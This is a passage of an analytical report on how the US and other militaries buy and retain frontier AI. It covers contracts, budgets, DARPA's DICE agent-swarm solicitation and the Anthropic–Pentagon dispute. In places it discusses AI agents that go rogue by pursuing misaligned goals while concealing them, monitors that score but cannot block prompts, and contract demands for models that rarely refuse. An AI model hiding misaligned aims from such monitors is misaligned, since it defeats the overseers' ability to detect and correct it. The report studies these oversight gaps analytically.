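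The US nuclear weapons laboratories, which belong to the Department of Energy rather than the Pentagon, have put a commercial model on their own hardware. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. A model installed this way is the easiest kind to retain, if the contract lets the laboratories keep it. But OpenAI was selling the same series of models to the public at the time. By late 2026, any copy from early 2025 was far behind what an ordinary subscriber could use, so the laboratories had little reason to keep one.

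### A head start, and what could lengthen it

Withholding models from the public has so far given security agencies a head start of about three months for general work. Restrictions on using the models for hacking last longer, but many civilians can get them lifted by passing a check. Neither gives militaries a lasting hold on capabilities that civilians lack. Offensive operations against foreign networks may well stay with governments, but private companies cannot legally carry them out, so there was no civilian market to abandon.

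*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that some NSA staff had lost access to the newer version of the model. They evidently had no copy they were free to keep using. US Cyber Command, the military's main force for computer network operations, doesn't seem to plan to preserve particular models either. Its chief AI officer told Axios that it was building systems that let operators switch between models from any company or country.

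The gap is most likely to grow through government control over releases. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a June executive order that lets developers offer their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary and the head start is short. Anthropic has promised this early access so that officials can test models and safeguards, which is different from using them in operations. But if Congress made the scheme compulsory and let officials block a release, security agencies could have a working model that no company was allowed to buy. The Commerce Department has already reserved the right to reimpose its restrictions on Anthropic.

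The gap would also last longer if safeguards stopped improving. Anthropic's safeguards still block much legitimate security work because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. If developers do not get better at telling the two apart as models become more capable, they may limit access to the vetted users they trust most, and governments would be among the last to lose it.

Competition limits how long security agencies can benefit from a withheld model. One developer's restriction is effective only until another developer releases an equally good model without it, and if that model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. Anthropic's forecast implies that rivals could match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. Security agencies would then keep an advantage only if they had a still better model, or custom tools like those Anthropic's engineers were reportedly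 helping the NSA build.

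## What defence budgets and solicitations show militaries are buying

The NSA's use of Mythos became public mainly through anonymous sources. Ordinary military purchases are better documented. Since 2025, most US military purchases of frontier AI have been of products that companies also buy, sometimes modified for military use.

### Awards and agreements since 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*, officials wanted the company to "prototype agentic workflows" by July 2026. OpenAI's examples of the work were health care for military families, analysis of purchasing data and cyber defence. A month later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards for AI agents to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each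 with the same ceiling.

Very little of this money was committed at the start. The Pentagon obligated just under $2 million when it signed OpenAI's contract, or 1% of the ceiling, according to its contract notice. CDAO's announcement of the July awards gives only ceilings.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. It gives no prices. The agreements cover networks for secret data and, as Breaking Defense (2026) explains, the most highly classified systems.

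The release calls all eight companies "frontier", but that number overstates how many frontier models the military gained. Nvidia mainly sells chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent out computing power. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released any model by then (Warren 2026). She also complained that the department had published "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

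Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon kept it out of the eight. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael told Vincent that depending on one supplier had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that supplier's model might not have "kept up with the frontier". A department that thinks this way will replace its models often, so it is unlikely to keep a model that companies have dropped.

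### How much staff use GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, in December 2025. By May 2026 it counted 1.3 million users, who had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". That is roughly 15 to 75 prompts per user in five months, so the average user did not rely on the platform heavily. The number of agents is uncertain, since a senior official had put it at 100,000 about a week earlier.

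Use has grown since. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried the platform and that about 500,000 used AI nearly every day. Mazol said only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. The next day Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever tried the platform, so at least one figure is out of date or counts something other than people. Mazol's is probably out of date, because Fortune (2026) had reported the same 1.7 million three weeks before.

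Most of these agents probably do short tasks. ChatGPT Mil, which joined the platform in August, offers chat, file handling and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with a user's standing instructions. Someone at OpenAI gave filling out travel forms as an example of what staff might automate (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official complained in September that other software could not call GenAI.mil's models and that the models could not work inside an email inbox. An agent with those limits would struggle with tasks that take days.

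The Pentagon also worries about inference costs. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told the conference where Mazol spoke that putting AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He wanted the department to match the size of each model to its task to reduce its computing needs and inference costs. Companies were doing the same in 2026 when they moved easy work to cheaper models. At least for office work, the Pentagon seems to respond to price much as a company would.

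### Military versions of commercial models

The models on GenAI.mil are special versions: ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government and a "special version of Gemini", as the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes it. All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data.

To make a military version of a public model, the developer may run the same model on more secure servers, give it different instructions and tools, or retrain it to behave differently. The Pentagon's description of ChatGPT Mil as "a familiar commercial experience" suggests it differs mainly in its servers and settings. Claude Gov, which refuses fewer requests, is a clearer case of changed behaviour. OpenAI has also offered national security agencies custom models on a limited basis.

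Retraining matters most to the claim that militaries will keep frontier AI capabilities that civilian markets give up, because it could give a military a capability that no company can buy. But a retrained model still starts from a commercial one. If the developer stopped improving the commercial model for lack of civilian customers, the military version would fall behind too.

### The 2027 budget request

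In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Congress would provide $1.1 trillion through its regular annual spending bills. The other $350 billion would be one-time money from a separate law passed through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. Nearly all the new money for AI and autonomy is in the $350 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists four such items, totalling $102.5 billion.

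| Item | One-time request | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, logistics, training and control software |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Computing centres and portable computing units |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

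The drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), along with $1 billion from the regular budget. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* puts the group's first budget at $225 million, so the request is about 240 times as large. Very little of the request is for frontier AI. The group would spend $16.9 billion on uncrewed vehicles, $14.4 billion on protecting more than 250 sites from drones, $13.5 billion on supply sites and containers, and $4.3 billion on personnel and training. The remaining $4.5 billion, or 8%, is for software and integration work to let autonomous machines operate together, and much of that may not use a frontier model.

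The computing request is more directly relevant to retention. The Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters of AI chips with large centres, many of them government-owned, including a "strategic training core". With its own computers, the military could keep running a model after its developer had withdrawn it, and might eventually train models itself. The $46 billion equals more than four years of spending on frontier development at this report's illustrative rate of $10 billion a year, but computers are only part of that spending, and the Pentagon would also need researchers.

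Without the drones, the AI items come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4% of the whole request. Scharre estimated current AI spending at about 1% of the defence budget. If Congress provided the money, it would be harder to argue that the United States isn't spending as though it were in a race.

### What Congress did with it

Congress has been cautious so far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the House and two committees had each backed the $1 billion in regular funding for DAWG by September. That is four times the group's first budget but less than 2% of what the Pentagon wanted for the group. The Senate Armed Services Committee also proposed limiting the group's funds until the Pentagon delivers reports required by earlier laws. None of the three bills included the $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal", the largest part of the computing request, because the Pentagon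 had requested it only as one-time funding.

*'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another reconciliation bill for defence. The Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* quotes Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, as saying that regular appropriations were the right way to fund the military. But in 2025 Congress used reconciliation to provide about $152 billion for defence, more than the $113.3 billion that the Pentagon had included in its 2026 request, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*.

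The Senate's draft spending bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* assigns $9.4 billion of that to missile defence. Even if drones and AI received all the rest, at least $43 billion of their $102.5 billion would still depend on a reconciliation law. The amount is probably much larger, because the committee also moved munitions contracts into the regular budget.

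### Agent Network

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes Agent Network among its pace-setting projects. Agent Network uses AI agents to watch operational data and offer options to commanders. The $500 million request for the pace-setting projects doesn't mention it by name, and the uses listed there are mostly the department's own processes, such as maintenance and intelligence reporting, rather than battle management. Agent Network's funding may come from a regular budget line, a classified one or an existing contract.

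Airlines and shipping companies run similar software that detects disruptions and proposes new plans. But no company needs options for a battle, so the complete system has no civilian buyer, even if every model in it is commercial.

### DARPA's search for long-running groups of agents

The clearest military request for long-horizon agents is *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, a June 2026 research solicitation from DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office. The office wants groups of agents that can carry out "sustained, long-time-horizon missions in contested environments while remaining under control".

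Most groups of AI agents today have an orchestrator, a central program or agent that hands out tasks and collects results. A large mission can overload it, and if it fails or an enemy takes it over, the whole group fails. DARPA wants agents to divide the work among themselves, and one suggested method is an auction. A user gives a mission to a few agents, and each can pass it on, take a part and offer the rest to others, or volunteer for all of it. If an agent later fails, the group auctions only that agent's task again.

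Each agent would have software called an adaptor, which handles its messages and keeps it to its assigned role. Researchers can inspect the internal workings of an open-weight model, so there the adaptor could compare the model's internal activity with and without the role and correct the model when it drifts from the role. With a closed commercial model, the adaptor could change only what surrounds the model, such as its memory and tools. DARPA would therefore pay for coordination and control, and use models that others had developed.

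| Phase | Length | Agents | Messages between agents | Steps for which each agent must keep its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 500 | 5,000 | Several, with no attack |
| 2 | 15 months | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1,000, under attack |
| 3 | 12 months | 100,000 | 1 million | 10,000, under attack |

The targets for every phase allow an average of ten messages per agent. If each of 100,000 agents messaged every other agent, they would exchange about 10 billion messages. Even at ten messages per agent, running the models could be expensive. If every agent took 10,000 steps at a tenth of a cent per step, one exercise would cost $1 million. DARPA asks bidders to avoid keeping every agent active all the time.

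DARPA does not believe this capability exists yet. It says current groups of agents "cannot reliably execute long-time-horizon missions", because individual agents lose track of their roles over many exchanges. The work is unlikely to begin before February 2027, so DICE is evidence of what the military hopes to have around 2030, not of what it has now.

The solicitation is unusually direct about safety. DARPA wants groups that can detect and isolate agents "going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission", meaning that an agent starts to pursue aims that conflict with its task. The planned tests are less demanding than that wording suggests, because researchers will tell some agents to act as though they had gone rogue, and the attacks will consist only of misleading information. A group could pass these tests and still miss an agent that concealed its aims. All the tests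 take place in simulation. By the third phase, agents may create other agents.

DARPA expects the developers to release the test platform publicly, although some later scenarios may be restricted. Outside researchers could then study much of the work, which they can't do with a classified deployment.

### Whether any civilian buyer funds the same thing

Companies already pay for parts of what DARPA wants. In its solicitation, DARPA names several commercial tools for coordinating agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, and concedes that central control may suit "predictable enterprise automation". Civilians have also tried agents without central control. DARPA says that one such group, the AI agents on the social network Moltbook, became less orderly and useful over time even without an attack.

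No civilian buyer is known to fund a system with all of these features: up to 100,000 agents, no central controller, and the ability to keep working after an enemy has cut the agents' communications and taken over some of them. A retailer, for example, can wait for a failed network to come back. The closest civilian need may be in disaster response, which DARPA mentions, or in running a power grid under cyberattack.

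DICE therefore looks like military research done before a market exists, as with early semiconductors. Companies never had this capability, so they couldn't have given it up. If the research succeeds, companies could adopt the coordination methods for their own agents, especially if DARPA's researchers publish them.

### Sorting the purchases

The table groups these purchases by function. "Altered" means that a civilian product does much the same job, but the military gets a special version or setting.

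| Purchase | Public amount | Civilian equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Four awards for agent prototypes, 2025 | $800 million in ceilings | Altered |
| Eight agreements for classified networks, 2026 | None given | Altered |
| ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government and Gemini on GenAI.mil | None given | Altered |
| Agents that staff build on GenAI.mil | None given | Same |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion requested | Same |
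| AI pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion requested | Mostly altered |
| Agent Network | No separate line | None for the whole system |
| DICE | Research awards still to come | None for the whole system |
| DAWG's drones and counter-drone systems | $54.6 billion requested | Mostly none |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion requested | Unknown |

Some of these judgments are close. The computing centres count as the same as civilian ones because companies buy the same chips, although few companies need portable computing units near a battlefield. Prototypes under the 2025 awards may include work that has no civilian equivalent and that neither the military nor its contractors have described.

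None of these purchases is known to be something that companies used to buy and then gave up, which is the kind of purchase that would support the retention claim. Companies still buy what is in the first two groups, and they mostly never bought what is in the last. The Pentagon also lags behind many of its suppliers' other customers. For example, the official who could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox was paying for Claude at home.

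### Other countries

Chinese military purchases look similar in published notices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the money went to narrow systems for tasks such as steering vehicles, analysing intelligence and predicting when equipment would need repair. CSET later examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that private companies and universities had won many of the contracts, alongside state-owned arms makers.

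By 2025 the Chinese military was seeking DeepSeek's models in some of its tenders. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so the military can keep a copy indefinitely without the company's help. Any Chinese business can do the same, which makes it hard for a capability in those models to become exclusively military. The public record of Chinese tenders is incomplete because China publishes fewer notices for sensitive work and has removed some from public view.

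European forces mostly buy or adapt commercial software. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in 2025, and France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer that sells the same family of models to businesses. Britain plans to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons. That system has no civilian equivalent, though much of the spending will probably go on networks and data.

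Ukraine's Brave1 programme gives grants to defence start-ups and helps them test and sell their products, mostly drones, ground robots, electronic warfare equipment and guidance software, often built from civilian parts. Small models that steer a drone towards its target after its radio link fails cost little to run, so they are poor evidence about military demand for expensive long-horizon agents. Ukraine's experience shows that an army can depend heavily on AI while buying little frontier AI.

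### What classified budgets hide

The customers most likely to keep a frontier capability publish the least about what they buy. In the supercomputer case, codebreakers kept machines that nearly everyone else had given up. The US government publishes its total intelligence spending, which exceeds $100 billion a year, but not what each agency buys. The Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its figures. Even in the public request, the only explanation of the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence is one sentence about using it to "accelerate disruptive capabilities".

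The gap may widen as frontier models spread to classified work. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would put them on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with a top-secret clearance. An agency could keep a discarded agent there for many years. The $200 million a year that this report used to illustrate a model's upkeep would be only about 0.2% of the intelligence budget.

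Continuing to develop frontier models in secret would be much harder than secretly keeping an old one for a single task. It would need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of researchers whose absence other laboratories would notice. The lack of public signs is therefore fairly good evidence that no agency is developing its own frontier models, but almost no evidence about whether one is keeping an old model.

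## What the contracts say about limits, refusals and oversight

If an armed force kept a frontier model that companies had given up, its contract with the developer could be one of the few outside limits on how it used the model. Its terms can forbid certain uses, affect how readily the model refuses a request, and give the developer a way to learn about faults. The Pentagon publishes few of its AI contract terms, so most of what outsiders know comes from lawsuits over public records and over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

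### The released records

In September 2026 The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract records, including paperwork from the July 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and from later amendments. The Intercept obtained the records by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

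The government blacked out large parts of the records. As the projects grew, the Pentagon added new products and services for contractors to supply, but the government withheld the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Only one released contract, OpenAI's, covers work on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts. The records therefore reveal more about the early prototypes than about classified use, which is also the hardest part for outsiders to learn about in other ways.

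### Briefings and placed engineers

All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies also take part in tabletop exercises, working through a simulated crisis.

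The test data could improve safety the most, because a developer could use it to find failures on military tasks before delivering a model. The Intercept doesn't mention any requirement that the Pentagon report failures during use, though the blacked-out passages may contain one.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessments instead, but the Pentagon needs both, because only the developer knows much about an unreleased model. The Pentagon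 would still learn little from these forecasts about a capability that companies had dropped, because its developer would have few new results to report.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 lets the company place engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations, to help staff install and use its models. These engineers might notice faults that nobody at OpenAI's offices could see. But their job is to make the system work for the customer, and secrecy rules would limit what they could tell colleagues without security clearance.

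The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out in full. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI negotiated a form of oversight that its rivals did not, because OpenAI's section appears in an amendment for classified networks, and the Google and xAI papers for that work had not been released. The heading also does not show whether OpenAI or the Pentagon does the overseeing.

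### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train public models to refuse some dangerous requests that a government user may have good reason to make. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A consumer chatbot would refuse an air force planning strikes far more often.

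One of the released OpenAI documents, an updated contract numbered P00003, lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among its deliverables. It defines these as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document accepting an expanded P00003 on 6 February 2026, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

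The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

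OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording, OpenAI had rejected it and the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the wording was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

Their account is plausible, because the signatures of 6 February may belong to a later text with the same number, and Evans's denial is specific enough that the final contract could disprove it. The Pentagon's denial is narrower because it covers only the "active" contract, and a clause could have been in force for a time and then removed. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. Until the final P00003 is public, the safest conclusion is that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. OpenAI does not dispute that request.

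Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that no longer mistakenly refuses lawful requests. If one request in 10,000 were unlawful, a model that refused only the unlawful requests would have a refusal rate of 0.01%. A model that carried out every unlawful request but refused one lawful request out of every 10,000 it received would have the same rate. No one could tell the two apart unless the contract specified which requests the model should refuse.

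### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage rules for the Pentagon were looser than those for its commercial customers, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew of both prohibitions when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

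In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

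Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally labelled it a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

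Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in the dispute. If a developer withdrew a model because it was dangerous, the government might try to use the same law to keep the model for military use. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so the dispute did not test whether that would work.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth objected mainly to a company having "veto power" over military operations. Unlike commanders, who answer to elected officials, a company's executives answer to its owners. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court, argued that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the public.

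Michael gave more specific reasons in a four-page memo and later declarations. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that new versions of the model could perform worse. He also said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to a restriction if officials called the company in real time to ask, which would work poorly for a commander under fire.

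The distrust grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor in January about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

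The Pentagon's worry about interruptions was understandable, because it had no second supplier ready. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reported that the military relied heavily on Claude for targeting in Iran even during the dispute. That reliance also weakens the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic, Claude's maker, was a threat.

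The government later stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company could secretly train its objections into the next version. This argument is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully predict a model's behaviour by inspecting it. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the appeal hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government also conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so the argument would apply equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

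### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He based this on how the company's models had behaved in training and tests, so the argument weakens as models improve.

Anthropic was concerned that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can draw conclusions from more data than any human staff could read. It also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. In a brief filed in the case, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) likewise called existing law inadequate to protect people from such surveillance. The Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, as Warren wrote to Hegseth in July.

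A promise to stay within the law would therefore still allow much of what Anthropic feared. Warren also noted that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force comes from its own directive, which it can rewrite without Congress.

The Pentagon's objection to a corporate veto is stronger for surveillance than for weapons. A manufacturer is well placed to judge what its product can do safely, but it has no special authority over how much surveillance a democracy should allow. Still, a company can decline to sell a product for a purpose it opposes, and a customer can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. The lawsuits concern what else the government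 may do to a company that refuses its terms.

### Two laws and two rulings

Because Hegseth had used two laws, two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
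| First ruling | 26 March: suspended the label | 8 April: declined to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The judge cited the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, Michael's friendly email, and a memo that officials wrote only after Hegseth had announced the label. The law also required officials to consider a milder measure, and there was no evidence that they had.

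The appeals court in Washington had been more cautious from the start. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". Its September ruling relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. The majority held that, under the legal definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains its own limits into a new version, whatever its motives.

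Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive, subversive acts because of the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage". Anthropic, however, had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being labelled a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat.

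On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote in late November that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 law remains in force.

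If the ruling stands, usage restrictions will be a much weaker check on military AI. A supplier that insists on them could lose its contract, and the Pentagon could also bar its other contractors from using the supplier's models in the department's systems. Small developers that depend on defence work would be most at risk.

### The limits OpenAI says it kept

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal reflected OpenAI's ban on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement of "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). In September, Evans gave a slightly different list, saying the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing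 autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions.

On surveillance, this sounds almost identical to Anthropic's restriction. On weapons, Altman's version might allow something that Anthropic's would forbid, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Evans's version is stricter.

The Intercept concluded that OpenAI's deal, as drafted, allows any use that the government considers legal. If so, the contract sets limits but lets the Pentagon interpret them, which would explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits after rejecting Anthropic's. Amodei reportedly called the deal's safety measures "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic. Outsiders cannot verify these assessments while the relevant sections are blacked out.

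### Senator Warren's questions

In a July letter, Warren asked Hegseth ten questions and requested answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. She had first written to him in March.

She asked for the full terms of the eight agreements announced in May and asked whether they were identical. She also asked whether any of the eight companies had received terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. Her other questions were about the use of AI to choose targets, the analysis of bulk data about Americans, and the tests the Pentagon runs to compare models from different suppliers.

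The records that The Intercept obtained answer few of these questions. They come from the four 2025 contracts, so they cover only three of the eight companies. Warren's question about tests may matter most for safety, because once a model is on a classified network, the Pentagon's own tests may be the main way to find its faults.

### What a supplier can see

The California court gives the clearest public account of what happens after a developer delivers a model. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy.

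The second layer is much weaker in Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down. The customer promises to follow the usage policy, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

The company knows little about how the military uses Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war in Iran, he said he did not know.

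Anthropic therefore could not have checked whether the Pentagon was following the restrictions they were fighting over. The restrictions could still have mattered, because they would have given military lawyers a reason to object and auditors a rule to test against. OpenAI may see more of how the military uses its models through the engineers it places with military units, but how much more depends on terms that are not public.

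### Fixing faults

When a public model misbehaves, users complain and the developer can often see the problem in its monitoring. The developer can tighten the safeguards quickly or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

On a classified network, someone in the military has to notice a fault and decide to report it. The report may have to leave out the secret details that would explain what went wrong, so the developer may struggle to reproduce the failure. The developer cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it must train a new model to fix a fault in the model itself. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the new model before approving it. Until then, staff must work around the fault or stop using the model.

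Civilian customers help find faults in Claude even though they never use the classified copy. If a bank's engineers discover that Claude misreads a certain kind of file, Anthropic can warn the Pentagon and correct the next version for everyone. If civilian customers stopped using Claude, Anthropic would lose these extra testers.

The Pentagon could easily keep an old copy of Claude, since Anthropic cannot delete it and only the contract or a government order would require its removal. But the appeals court accepted that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon's fear of a sabotaged update also makes sense only if it plans to keep updating the model.

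The Pentagon removed Claude while companies kept buying it, the reverse of keeping a model that civilian markets give up. Michael told Vincent that users of the Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He had a strong incentive to say so, but the Pentagon did replace Claude in Maven within months.

### Outside the United States

These contracts and rulings are American. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute could not have taken this shape in Europe. The technical limits apply elsewhere too, because no supplier can monitor a model running on a network it cannot access. An armed force that downloads published weights, as China's can with DeepSeek's models, may have no contract with the developer. Without one, the developer has no agreed way to learn of faults, and the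 military has no promise of help in fixing them.

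## Which outside checks apply to military AI, and what audits of its testing have found

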